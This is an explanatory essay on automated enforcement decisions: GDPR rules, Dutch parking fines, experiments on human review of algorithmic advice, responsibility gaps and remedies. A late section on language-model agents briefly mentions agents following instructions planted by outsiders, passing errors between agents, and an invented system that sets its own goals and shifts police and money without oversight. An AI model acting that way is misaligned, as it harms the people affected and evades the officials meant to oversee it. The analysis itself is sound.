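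It is looser about when machines may decide alone. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A minister can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could make the test stricter or easier to meet.

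The Act makes similar changes for the police. They may withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The government argued that the old rule was restrictive and hard to interpret, so organisations avoided automation even where it would have been harmless and helpful. This argument has some merit. People who qualify for a permit gain nothing from waiting three weeks for a clerk to confirm it, and the dispute over "solely" shows that the old wording was unclear.

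The case is weaker for coercive decisions. Under the EU rule, a legislature has to authorise the automation and provide safeguards before an authority uses it. The British safeguards mostly help people who respond after the decision, and many won't. In Western Australia, only about one in 16 people contested a seatbelt fine. A right to ask for a human doesn't help someone who never opens the letter, as in Michigan. The EU rule's requirement for safeguards matters because a statute alone doesn't guarantee them. Australia's parliament passed dozens of provisions allowing computers to decide, many without safeguards.

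In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. This would matter more to banks than to public authorities, which would still need a law to authorise such decisions. The member states agreed a position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's GDPR changes, covering research, data breaches and sensitive data but not Article 22. The original article still applies for now. The Council cannot open negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according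 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### A scan-car fine under these tests

A Dutch parking fine is a decision with legal effects, because the driver owes money. The plate reader and the database query are automated, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the officer who looks at the photographs and clicks contributes to the decision.

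In Delft, the officer can drop a case or send a colleague to the car. This looks like meaningful review if officers use those powers when the photographs leave doubt.

Review done entirely from a desk is more doubtful. An officer can catch a misread plate if the car's make or colour does not match the register. But if the camera has missed a disabled person's parking card, the officer lacks the deciding fact, and the driver who could supply it does not yet know about the fine. Under the Dutch authority's test, a review without the relevant information may not be meaningful. A review that takes two and a half seconds is also done under time pressure.

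The SCHUFA ruling suggests looking at what officers do with the flags. Queensland's contractors rejected about 19 flags in 20, so it would be hard to say that they drew strongly on the software. A municipality that fined 99 of every 100 flagged cars might have an excellent system, but it would need evidence that its officers were checking the flags.

If the click fails the test and the fine counts as solely automated, the fine could still be lawful. A plate lookup compares records without predicting anything about the driver, so it probably is not profiling, and the Dutch exception could apply. The municipality would then need sufficient safeguards. It helps the municipality's case that drivers can object and go to court, but most of the municipalities surveyed made drivers pay while they waited for an outcome, and most fines did not tell them enough about the scan car. The AI Act would probably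 add nothing, since reading number plates for parking is not on its list of high-risk uses.

The driver's right to an explanation also depends on whether the officer's review was meaningful. If it was, the GDPR does not guarantee an account of the automated logic, although the municipality must still give reasons under Dutch administrative law. If it was not, the driver can ask how the system reached its result. For someone who mistyped a plate in a parking app, a useful answer would be one sentence: the system found no payment for this car, but would have found one if the last letter had been a B instead of a D.

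## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

Whether an officer's review of a fine is meaningful depends on how often the officer would notice the system's errors. Researchers can measure this by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Very few of these experiments involve police or inspectors. Most of the evidence comes from judges, child welfare staff, military cadets and people recruited online.

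### What a reviewer gains and loses

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people for fraud, and 100 of them are innocent. A reviewer catches 60% of these errors and wrongly clears 5% of the people who did commit fraud. The agency then accuses 40 innocent people instead of 100, but it also lets 45 of the 900 fraudsters go.

Without a reviewer, the agency would have accused all 100 innocent people and let none of the flagged fraudsters go. The review therefore reduces total mistakes only from 100 to 85. This is still a large improvement if accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a fraudster, as criminal law assumes.

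Both numbers change when the reviewer has less time. Someone in a hurry may approve nearly everything, which leaves more innocent people accused but lets fewer fraudsters go. Or the reviewer may start guessing, which makes both numbers worse. The rates in the table are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct flags wrongly cleared | Innocent people still accused | Fraudsters let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
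| Has enough time | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 |
| Hurried, approves nearly everything | 20% | 1% | 80 | 9 |
| Hurried, often guesses | 40% | 8% | 60 | 72 |
| Clears one flag in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |

The careful reviewer in the first row rejects 105 flags, and the random one in the last row rejects 100. An agency that counted only rejections could hardly tell them apart. For the same reason, the fact that Queensland's revenue officers dropped 17% of camera cases is little evidence of how carefully they reviewed them.

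Automation bias would produce something like the second row. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) explains that people may discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make an error, even if it still does better than they do. Such a reviewer would catch many of the system's errors but also let many fraudsters go.

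### Experiments with simulated decisions

In early experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants had no legal training, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed. They saw only a short profile of each defendant, so they knew little that the score had not already taken into account.

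A reviewer may spot an error but not correct it if doing so is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Labelling data has much lower stakes than fining someone, but extra effort probably affects reviewers of fines in the same way. If a parking officer can approve a fine with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, more wrong fines will get through.

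Reviewers can also follow advice selectively. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

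Selective adherence would matter in enforcement because an average catch rate can hide it. If the 100 innocent people in the fraud example belong to two groups of 50, a reviewer might catch 35 errors in one group and 25 in the other. The overall rate would still be 60%, but 15 people in the first group and 25 in the second would be wrongly accused.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a larger test in 2025, with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making simulated hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. Choosing between job applicants differs from deciding whether somebody broke a rule, but people reviewing enforcement decisions are likely to miss discrimination too, because it can be invisible in a single file, as it was in the Dutch benefits case.

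People trained for serious decisions may do better than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with ordinary Americans. The cadets were less susceptible to automation bias, and their views of AI were better calibrated. Cadets are among the participants in this research most similar to police officers, since both train for work that can involve force. The paper suggests that training can reduce automation bias. That is plausible, but West Point also selects its cadets, and the comparison can't separate the effects of training and selection. The paper also warns of risks beyond automation bias in individual operators, because senior officers decide which systems to adopt.

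### Child welfare workers and faulty scores

One of the most encouraging results comes from a public agency with coercive powers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer gives them a risk score for each report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the computer display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correctly calculated one, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

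The workers had information that did not depend on the score, including what the caller had told them. Michigan's employees had no such information when they assessed fraud from averaged wages. The study examined records from one county after the fault had occurred, so it was not a randomised experiment. A correctly calculated score could also be a poor prediction. But the study covered real decisions by trained staff, and in that respect it is better evidence about enforcement than any of the online experiments.

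### Bail decisions with and without a score

American courts have tested a scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment in randomised trials. It uses a person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one if released before trial. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation to the judge.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found in preliminary data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though it may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then used 1,891 cases to examine whether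 the score had made the judge's decisions more accurate.

In bail decisions, it is difficult to measure whether human reviewers catch a system's errors. Court records show when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't show when a judge demands cash bail unnecessarily, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without it.

Randomisation avoids part of this problem. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave if released without bail, though nobody knows this figure. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who go on to behave, and with it 620. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so the score must have prevented 20 unnecessary demands for bail. The researchers can calculate this from the 600 and the 620 without knowing the 700.

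In the actual trial, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and about 25% after seeing it. The score therefore had some influence on the judge, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. Because the score never decided a case by itself, they could only calculate a range for how accurate its recommendations would have been, but they found that following them would have imposed unnecessary bail on more people than the judge did. They also tried Llama 3, a language model, in place of the score, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

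Whether the judge or the score does better depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. For violent crime, the judge did better even when an unnecessary demand for bail counted only about a third as much as a release followed by violence. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only when an unnecessary demand counted at least about 1.6 times as much as a missed date.

These results give stronger support for keeping the judge than for buying the scoring tool. They are interim, cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and come from one county.

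*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial in Utah, covering 9,855 cases in four counties. The trial is closer to a desk review of camera fines because judges made the first bail decision online from written files, without a hearing where the defendant or a lawyer could tell them what the file had left out. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up.

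In this study, the judges were harsher than the score's recommendations. They demanded cash bail where the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the score and 46.1% when they could. Since the score recommended release in roughly two-thirds of cases, these figures amount to about 80% and 72% of the people recommended for release. The Wisconsin judge, by contrast, was usually more lenient than the recommendation when the two disagreed. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a human reviewer will make an automated system's decisions more lenient.

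Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing, because it predicts what a person will do without bail, not whether bail would change that. For example, two defendants may each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail, and so have the same score. If bail would cut the first person's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%, the judge has a reason to demand bail only from the first.

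The researchers could not say in general whether Utah's judges decided better with the score. The more weight they gave to the cost of bail itself, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it. Their calculation assumes they had all the information that influenced the judges, which is more believable than usual because the judges worked from files the researchers could read.

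Neither trial measures how many factual mistakes an official would catch. Bail scores predict what a defendant will do, and a judge cannot check that prediction when deciding bail. Most enforcement systems report something that has already happened, such as a car parked without payment, and an official can often compare the report with other evidence. The trials are better evidence of how officials with real authority treat advice, and the officials in them often disagreed with it.

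### Sentencing scores in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began scoring many people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If someone scored below a cutoff, the sentencing form recommended an alternative to jail or prison. The judge could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical, so a difference in their sentences mostly shows the effect of the recommendation.

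People just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But of all the people with a recommendation, judges kept fewer than half out of jail or prison. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by four. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

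Researchers who judge sentences only by reoffending would count a lenient sentence for a 19-year-old as an error if he or she reoffends. But the judge may have understood the risk and thought that prison would be unjust. Similarly, a reviewer might override a parking fine because the driver was rushing someone to hospital, even though the system's report was correct.

Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges used their discretion to treat white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. The study is not a randomised experiment, and prosecutors shaped many of the sentences through plea deals.

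Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low risk score may make leniency safer for judges, because they can point to it if the person reoffends. In enforcement, the same incentive would often favour punishment, because officials can blame the system for a wrong flag they approved but not for a correct flag they rejected.

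### Green's case against oversight policies

Green later surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, he argued that these policies assume, without testing, that people can provide this oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his more serious charge, that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency that might otherwise have had to fix or abandon a bad system can promise that a person will check its results, and then blame that person when a mistake gets through.

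Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, gives Green some support. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better than the person, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed both.

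That pattern makes sense, because a reviewer can improve on a system only by knowing when it is wrong. But the better of the two is a demanding standard. A reviewer using the software can do worse than the reviewer alone and still do better than the software alone, which is the relevant comparison if an agency will use the software anyway.

Green's claim that people generally can't oversee algorithms is too strong for the evidence from Allegheny County. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. None of these experiments tested whether a promise of human review persuades governments to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. Some cases fit his description, such as when ICE defended the student terminations as the result of case-by-case review.

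Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. He does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the reviewers. Supporters of better-designed review can accept most of this. They disagree with him mainly about how often an agency could produce that evidence.

### Ways to improve a review

An agency can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the system's answer. In a 2021 online experiment about nutrition, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did, but participants liked them less. Nobody knows whether tired officers would keep making the effort for months. Asking first would be easy to try in parking enforcement.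 The officer would type the number plate from the photograph, and the program would then compare it with the software's reading.

Agencies can also mix cases with known errors into the review queue. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the agency must make sure none leads to a fine.

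A different test works even when nobody knows the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment in college admissions, examines whether reviewers would decide differently about the same applicant if the algorithm had produced a different score. A benefits agency could give two groups of caseworkers the same old file, with a high fraud score for one group and a low score for the other. If the group shown the high score recommended stopping the benefit far more often, the score would be driving the decision. That result would also be useful evidence in a dispute over the European rule on solely automated decisions.

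Workload limits would give hurried reviewers like those in the table more time for each flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on automated advice. Reviewing 1,000 flags takes about 42 minutes at two and a half seconds each, and nearly 17 hours at a minute each. Spending a minute on each of the 3 to 5 million fines that the large Dutch municipalities issue would take about 50,000 to 83,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 30 to 50 full-time officers, plus the time spent on flags they reject. That seems affordable for a system that charges drivers at least €250 million.

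The same paper cites evidence that people rely less on automated advice when they have to answer to others for their decisions. An agency could ask officers to explain a sample of approvals as well as rejections. Asking only about rejections would give officers another reason to approve.

Sometimes the best design is to show reviewers the advice less often. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the Dane County judge should see the score only in a small number of cases with several high risk ratings, and that this would have lowered the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it. Enforcement agencies usually can't hide the system's output completely, because the flag is the reason a case reaches an officer. But they can hide the similarity score beside a face match, or a note that a colleague has already approved the match, until the officer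 has compared the photographs.

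## Whether anyone is responsible when a system decides

Better-designed reviews would catch more errors, but some would still get through, and the people harmed would want to know who is responsible. The table compares the main cases on that question.

| Case | What the system did | Who approved the result | Who could have stopped it | Who paid | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
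| Dutch scan-car fines | Looked up number plates in parking records | A parking officer, often at a desk | The officer or the municipality | Drivers, with refunds after successful objections | None reported |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications by risk | Tax officials, then judges | The tax administration, the courts or parliament | Families, later the state | The government resigned |
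| Robodebt | Averaged yearly earnings to calculate debts | Cabinet approved the scheme; software or staff raised each debt | Officials and ministers | Taxpayers | Two findings of corruption, no prosecutions |
| Michigan fraud findings | Inferred fraud from mismatched records and questionnaires | Often nobody | The agency's managers | Taxpayers | A court ruled for the two officials still being sued |
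| Horizon prosecutions | Calculated shortfalls, some caused by software faults | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | The Post Office, Fujitsu, a prosecutor or a court | Mostly taxpayers | No charges so far; police are focusing on 15 suspects |
| Arrest of Robert Williams | Ranked photographs by similarity | A sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate | Any of them, or the detectives | The city of Detroit | None in the settlement |
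| Foreign students' records | Matched names with a crime database | A division chief, in bulk | ICE, the State Department or the chief | Students, who got no damages | None ordered by the courts |

In every case somebody could have stopped the harm, but few of those people faced personal consequences. The only formal findings against individual officials were the two in Robodebt, both for misleading other officials. The police investigation into Horizon likewise concerns possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. It seems easier to punish someone for lying than for running a system that accuses people without evidence, because there are long-standing rules against lying to a court or an ombudsman.

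The cases differ most in where the fault lay. The Michigan and Robodebt systems relied on a bad inference, Horizon had software faults, and the Detroit search found a lookalike. In Akshar Patel's case, the match was correct but ICE misused it, so better software would not have helped him.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that automation can cause harms for which nobody deserves blame, however thoroughly anyone investigates. The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. With one step that he leaves mostly unstated, it runs:

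1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. Some harms caused by learning machines therefore have nobody who deserves the blame.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps settle who is responsible. Users who follow it know what the machine will do and accept responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

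Matthias thinks learning upsets this arrangement. He imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and error.

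Some accidents are already nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases more common, and he thinks society cannot realistically give the machines up.

### Written rules and learned models

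Most of the cases in the table fall outside this argument, by Matthias's own account. He writes that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's, and that people can always find and fix them. An official could have discovered Robodebt's fault by testing the calculation on a seasonal worker. Michigan's logic trees and ICE's name matching were also conventional programs.

Matthias is too optimistic about large programs. People wrote Horizon too, and many of its faults took years to come to light. But some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of faults while the prosecutions continued, so they can't plead that the software was unpredictable.

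Face recognition does use learned models, and nobody could have predicted that the software would match a blurred picture of a thief to Robert Williams's old driving licence. But anyone who understood face searches could have predicted that they would often return innocent lookalikes, and the state police had printed a warning on the result. The match led to Williams's arrest only because people chose to use it to get a warrant.

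The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use, because testing cannot cover what they will learn later. An agency can test a model that stays fixed after training and find out roughly how often it is wrong.

It is harder to say how much someone must foresee to deserve blame. Matthias thinks that a general statistic is not enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by a particular lift. That standard seems too demanding for coercive decisions. Suppose an agency knows that 2% of its system's fraud flags are wrong, and it sends out 10,000 accusations without checking them. It will accuse about 200 innocent people, and not knowing beforehand who they are is a poor excuse.

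The law of war offers a counterargument. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, discuss the case of a commander called Blaškić, in which an international tribunal considered when commanders are criminally liable for their troops' offences. Its appeal judges held that knowing of some risk, however low, was insufficient. The commander needed information that put him on notice of offences. (The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader standard for military commanders, which includes what they should have known.)

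Criminal liability is harder to establish than blame, but the idea of notice is useful here. An official who knows only that all software has faults is much like a commander who knows only that soldiers sometimes commit crimes. The Robodebt department had far more specific information, because tribunals had repeatedly rejected its averaging. The Post Office had Simon Clarke's advice about undisclosed bugs.

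A true responsibility gap would be a harm that nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee or prevent. Single errors can fit that description. If a well-tested camera and a careful officer both misread a muddy number plate, probably nobody deserves blame, and the municipality should refund the fine. Errors on the scale of Robodebt are much less likely to fit, because by the thousandth complaint about the same fault, the agency has been warned about it.

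### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, the demand for someone to blame has no basis, so there is still no gap.

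This argument is persuasive about blame, but people who are harmed also want explanations. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) cites a literature survey that separates gaps in blame from gaps in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation for an official decision. The Michigan claimant Martin had no explanation until the end of her case, whether or not anyone at the agency deserved blame.

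Another reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine and can answer for that choice. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, considers a version modelled on military command, in which the senior managers of a company that releases an autonomous robot answer for what the robot does. If the law makes this clear in advance, managers know what they are taking on and have a reason to build in safeguards such as an off switch. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) similarly proposes that people who design or use opaque medical systems can take on responsibility for them.

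Whether a rule can create responsibility in this way is disputed. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that people in this debate often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. On one view, people either are responsible or are not, and we try to track that fact when we blame them. On the other, our practices of blame determine who is responsible, so a society can make someone responsible by fairly assigning them the duty beforehand. The second view makes it much easier to close a responsibility gap. But on either view, an official who knowingly deploys a dangerous system has done something blameworthy.

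The reply is particularly strong for law enforcement. Matthias thinks society needs learning machines for tasks that simpler programs can't handle, such as planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But an agency can usually manage without automatic accusations. Michigan, for example, stopped making them and continued to pay unemployment benefits.

The main reply is the problem of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes this as a bad outcome at an organisation where so many people took part that no individual is clearly responsible. The decision to deploy Robodebt, for example, passed through two departments, a minister and a Cabinet committee. Danaher adds that when a large team builds a system and no member controls the final product, each member will bear little of any blame left for its creators.

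However, several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If three people push a stranger's car off a cliff together, each is to blame for the loss of the whole car. The argument for reducing each person's blame is stronger when each knows only some of the facts. An official who knows that a program averages earnings, and a lawyer who knows that the law forbids it, may each deserve less blame than one person who knew both facts.

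Someone can still be to blame for the two never having spoken. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps arise from how organisations structure delegation, not from complexity. On that view, an agency can prevent many of them by deciding in advance who must collect legal advice, complaints and test results. *Find the Gap* (2024) points out that people inside these systems rarely have roles that require them to answer to those they may harm. Andre Watson of ICE explained the student terminations in public because a judge questioned him.

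### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching records, deciding what to look at next and sending letters. None of the cases in the table involved one. The closest is Greece's platform for objections to insurance fines, which drafts recommendations for an official. Santoro argues that human review is inadequate for agents, but his main example is an invented city. The city's system sets its own intermediate goals and gradually moves police patrols and public money between neighbourhoods, although no single decision is clearly wrong.

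AI agents would strengthen the second step of Matthias's argument. An agency that told an AI agent to recover overpayments would have no formula like Robodebt's to read. The agent might ask one claimant's employer for pay records and accuse the next claimant without requesting any.

Mistakes would also be harder to trace to one party. Krook points out that an agent acts on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, which can include instructions planted by an outsider. When several agents work together, one can pass an error to the next. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (2026), a review of 21 publications, lists seven recurring problems, including the spread of errors and the difficulty of attributing them. The review concerns hospitals, but a chain of agents handling benefit claims would probably have these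 two problems as well.

Officials are still responsible for choosing to deploy an agent. If they know that its next step is hard to predict, they have a good reason not to let it impose debts on its own. Krook, who writes about agents that commit crimes, proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, so that they could not avoid liability by saying they did not intend the result.

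Speed is a more serious difficulty. Malik and colleagues observe that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. An enforcement agent could send 10,000 accusations overnight, before anyone could complain about the first. But the agency could give itself a warning by holding the letters for a week while staff checked 200 of them at random. If 2% of the accusations were false, the sample would contain about four false ones on average and would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one. An agency that skipped this check could hardly claim later that nobody could have known about the errors.

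### The wish to punish someone

Danaher argues that people who suffer harm tend to want a wrongdoer punished, but when a robot causes the harm, the robot and its makers may not deserve punishment. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He distinguishes it from a gap in compensation, which the law could fill with insurance or strict liability. Paying the victim does not satisfy the wish to punish, and fining an organisation may not either. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their companies.

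Kneer and Christen tested how 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany assign responsibility in such a case. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and a pilot who instead bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI system for others. Participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

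Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average still rated it above the middle of the scale. They blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending a human pilot. The total responsibility they assigned to the general and the pilot was about the same in both cases. Some of the blame that would have gone to a human pilot therefore went to the general, but much of it went to a machine that can't be held accountable. The general who sent the AI also got less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb.

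A war crime is very different from an unjustified benefit debt, so the result may not carry over to enforcement. But a laboratory experiment with lower stakes had a similar result. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), participants could let either another player or an algorithm do a task that affected someone else's pay, and others could then punish them. According to Kneer and Christen, people who delegated to a machine were better able to escape punishment. If the public reacts similarly to enforcement errors, an agency head has something to gain by blaming "the system".

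Danaher worries that a retribution gap could lead people to punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. He also sees an opportunity for people who oppose retributive punishment altogether. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by questioning the wish to punish. It uses a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us reason to distrust it. If the argument works, governments need not satisfy that wish, though they would still have to deal with angry citizens.

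Danaher concedes that strict believers in deserved punishment would see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. They should be more concerned about Robodebt and Horizon, where some people may deserve punishment and not get it. The two Robodebt officials avoided prosecution because of the rules on compelled evidence, which would have protected them just as well if the department had used paper files.

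### The junior reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) treats this as a fault in the law, because the nearest operator may be the wrong person to hold liable.

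Suppose a benefits agency gives a new employee 600 fraud flags to review in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds for each. Her screen shows a risk score and an averaged wage but no payslips, and she needs a supervisor's signature to reject a flag. She approves a false accusation, the claimant loses his home, and the agency tells a newspaper that an employee made a mistake.

The agency's statement is true but misleading. The employee approved the accusation, but she had no evidence that it was false and little time to look for any. The managers who set her quota and designed the screen had more control over the error than she did. If her screen had shown the payslips and they had plainly cleared the claimant, she would deserve some of the blame, even as a junior employee.

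One way to judge such cases is to ask whether another careful person in the same job would have caught the error. An agency can find out by planting known errors in the queue. If nearly all its reviewers miss a certain kind of error, the job is probably at fault.

The officers in the American face recognition cases fare differently under this test. Richard Jager had both men's driving licences in front of him, and the differences between them gave a careful officer reason to doubt the match. The timekeeping sergeant who approved the warrant request for Robert Williams was poorly placed to spot the problem, though he could have declined to sign a request he wasn't competent to judge.

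Among the cases, Horizon is the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The subpostmasters operated the system but could not see its error logs, and the Post Office blamed them for the system's faults. In the student case, the government's lawyer suggested that a contractor or junior employee might have picked the wrong menu entry, but a different entry would not have given ICE a lawful ground for terminating Patel's record.

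### Four remedies

Governments can respond in several ways when an automated system harms people. The table compares four remedies by what each would provide.

| Remedy | Compensation | Someone who must explain | Reason to prevent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior officer | No | Yes | Strong, if the officer can stop the system |
| Strict liability of the agency | Yes | Only if a case reaches court | Strong, if the agency's own budget pays |
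| Contractor liability | Yes, if the claimant can trace the fault | Only if a case reaches court | Strong for faults the contractor controls |
| Compensation without fault | Yes, and probably fastest | No | Weak, unless the agency contributes |

A named senior officer would help most with the problem of many hands. Before a system goes live, the agency would name one official who receives the complaints, test results and court rulings about it and can switch it off. Under Robodebt, that official would have had to respond to the tribunal decisions against income averaging.

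An official named as responsible for an automated system may be blamed for errors that he or she could not control. Danaher recalls General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for crimes that Japanese troops committed in the Philippines during the Second World War. His communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Naming an official is fair only if he or she has the staff to find out about errors and the authority to act on them.

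Under strict liability, an agency pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. International law already has a similar rule for attributing acts to states. As Malik and colleagues explain, the conduct of a state's organ counts as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried it out.

Requiring an agency to compensate everyone its system wrongly harms can give it a large incentive to reduce errors. Suppose a system wrongly costs 5,000 people $1,500 each in a year, or $7.5 million in total. If claimants must prove fault and only one in ten succeeds, the agency pays $750,000. Spending $3 million to halve the errors would then save it only $375,000 in compensation. If the agency had to compensate everyone, the same spending would save it $3.75 million and be worthwhile. The incentive works only if compensation comes out of the agency's own budget. When the general treasury pays, the officials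 who could fix the system lose little.

Danaher worries that strict rules could discourage useful robots. This concern matters less for coercive systems, since a delay in automating fraud accusations mainly costs the agency money. But an agency facing large payments might stop pursuing difficult cases of real fraud, so the payments should reflect the harm done to people it wrongly accused.

Making contractors liable would cover companies that know about faults before the agency does, as Fujitsu sometimes did. But on its own, it would leave claimants to work out whose component failed. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* argues that existing rules tend to put all the liability on one or a few parties, so others who influenced the outcome may escape it. It would be better for the agency to compensate claimants in full and then recover a share from the contractor, since the agency has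 the contract and can demand the records. Santoro would require suppliers to demonstrate limits on what a system can do before they win the contract.

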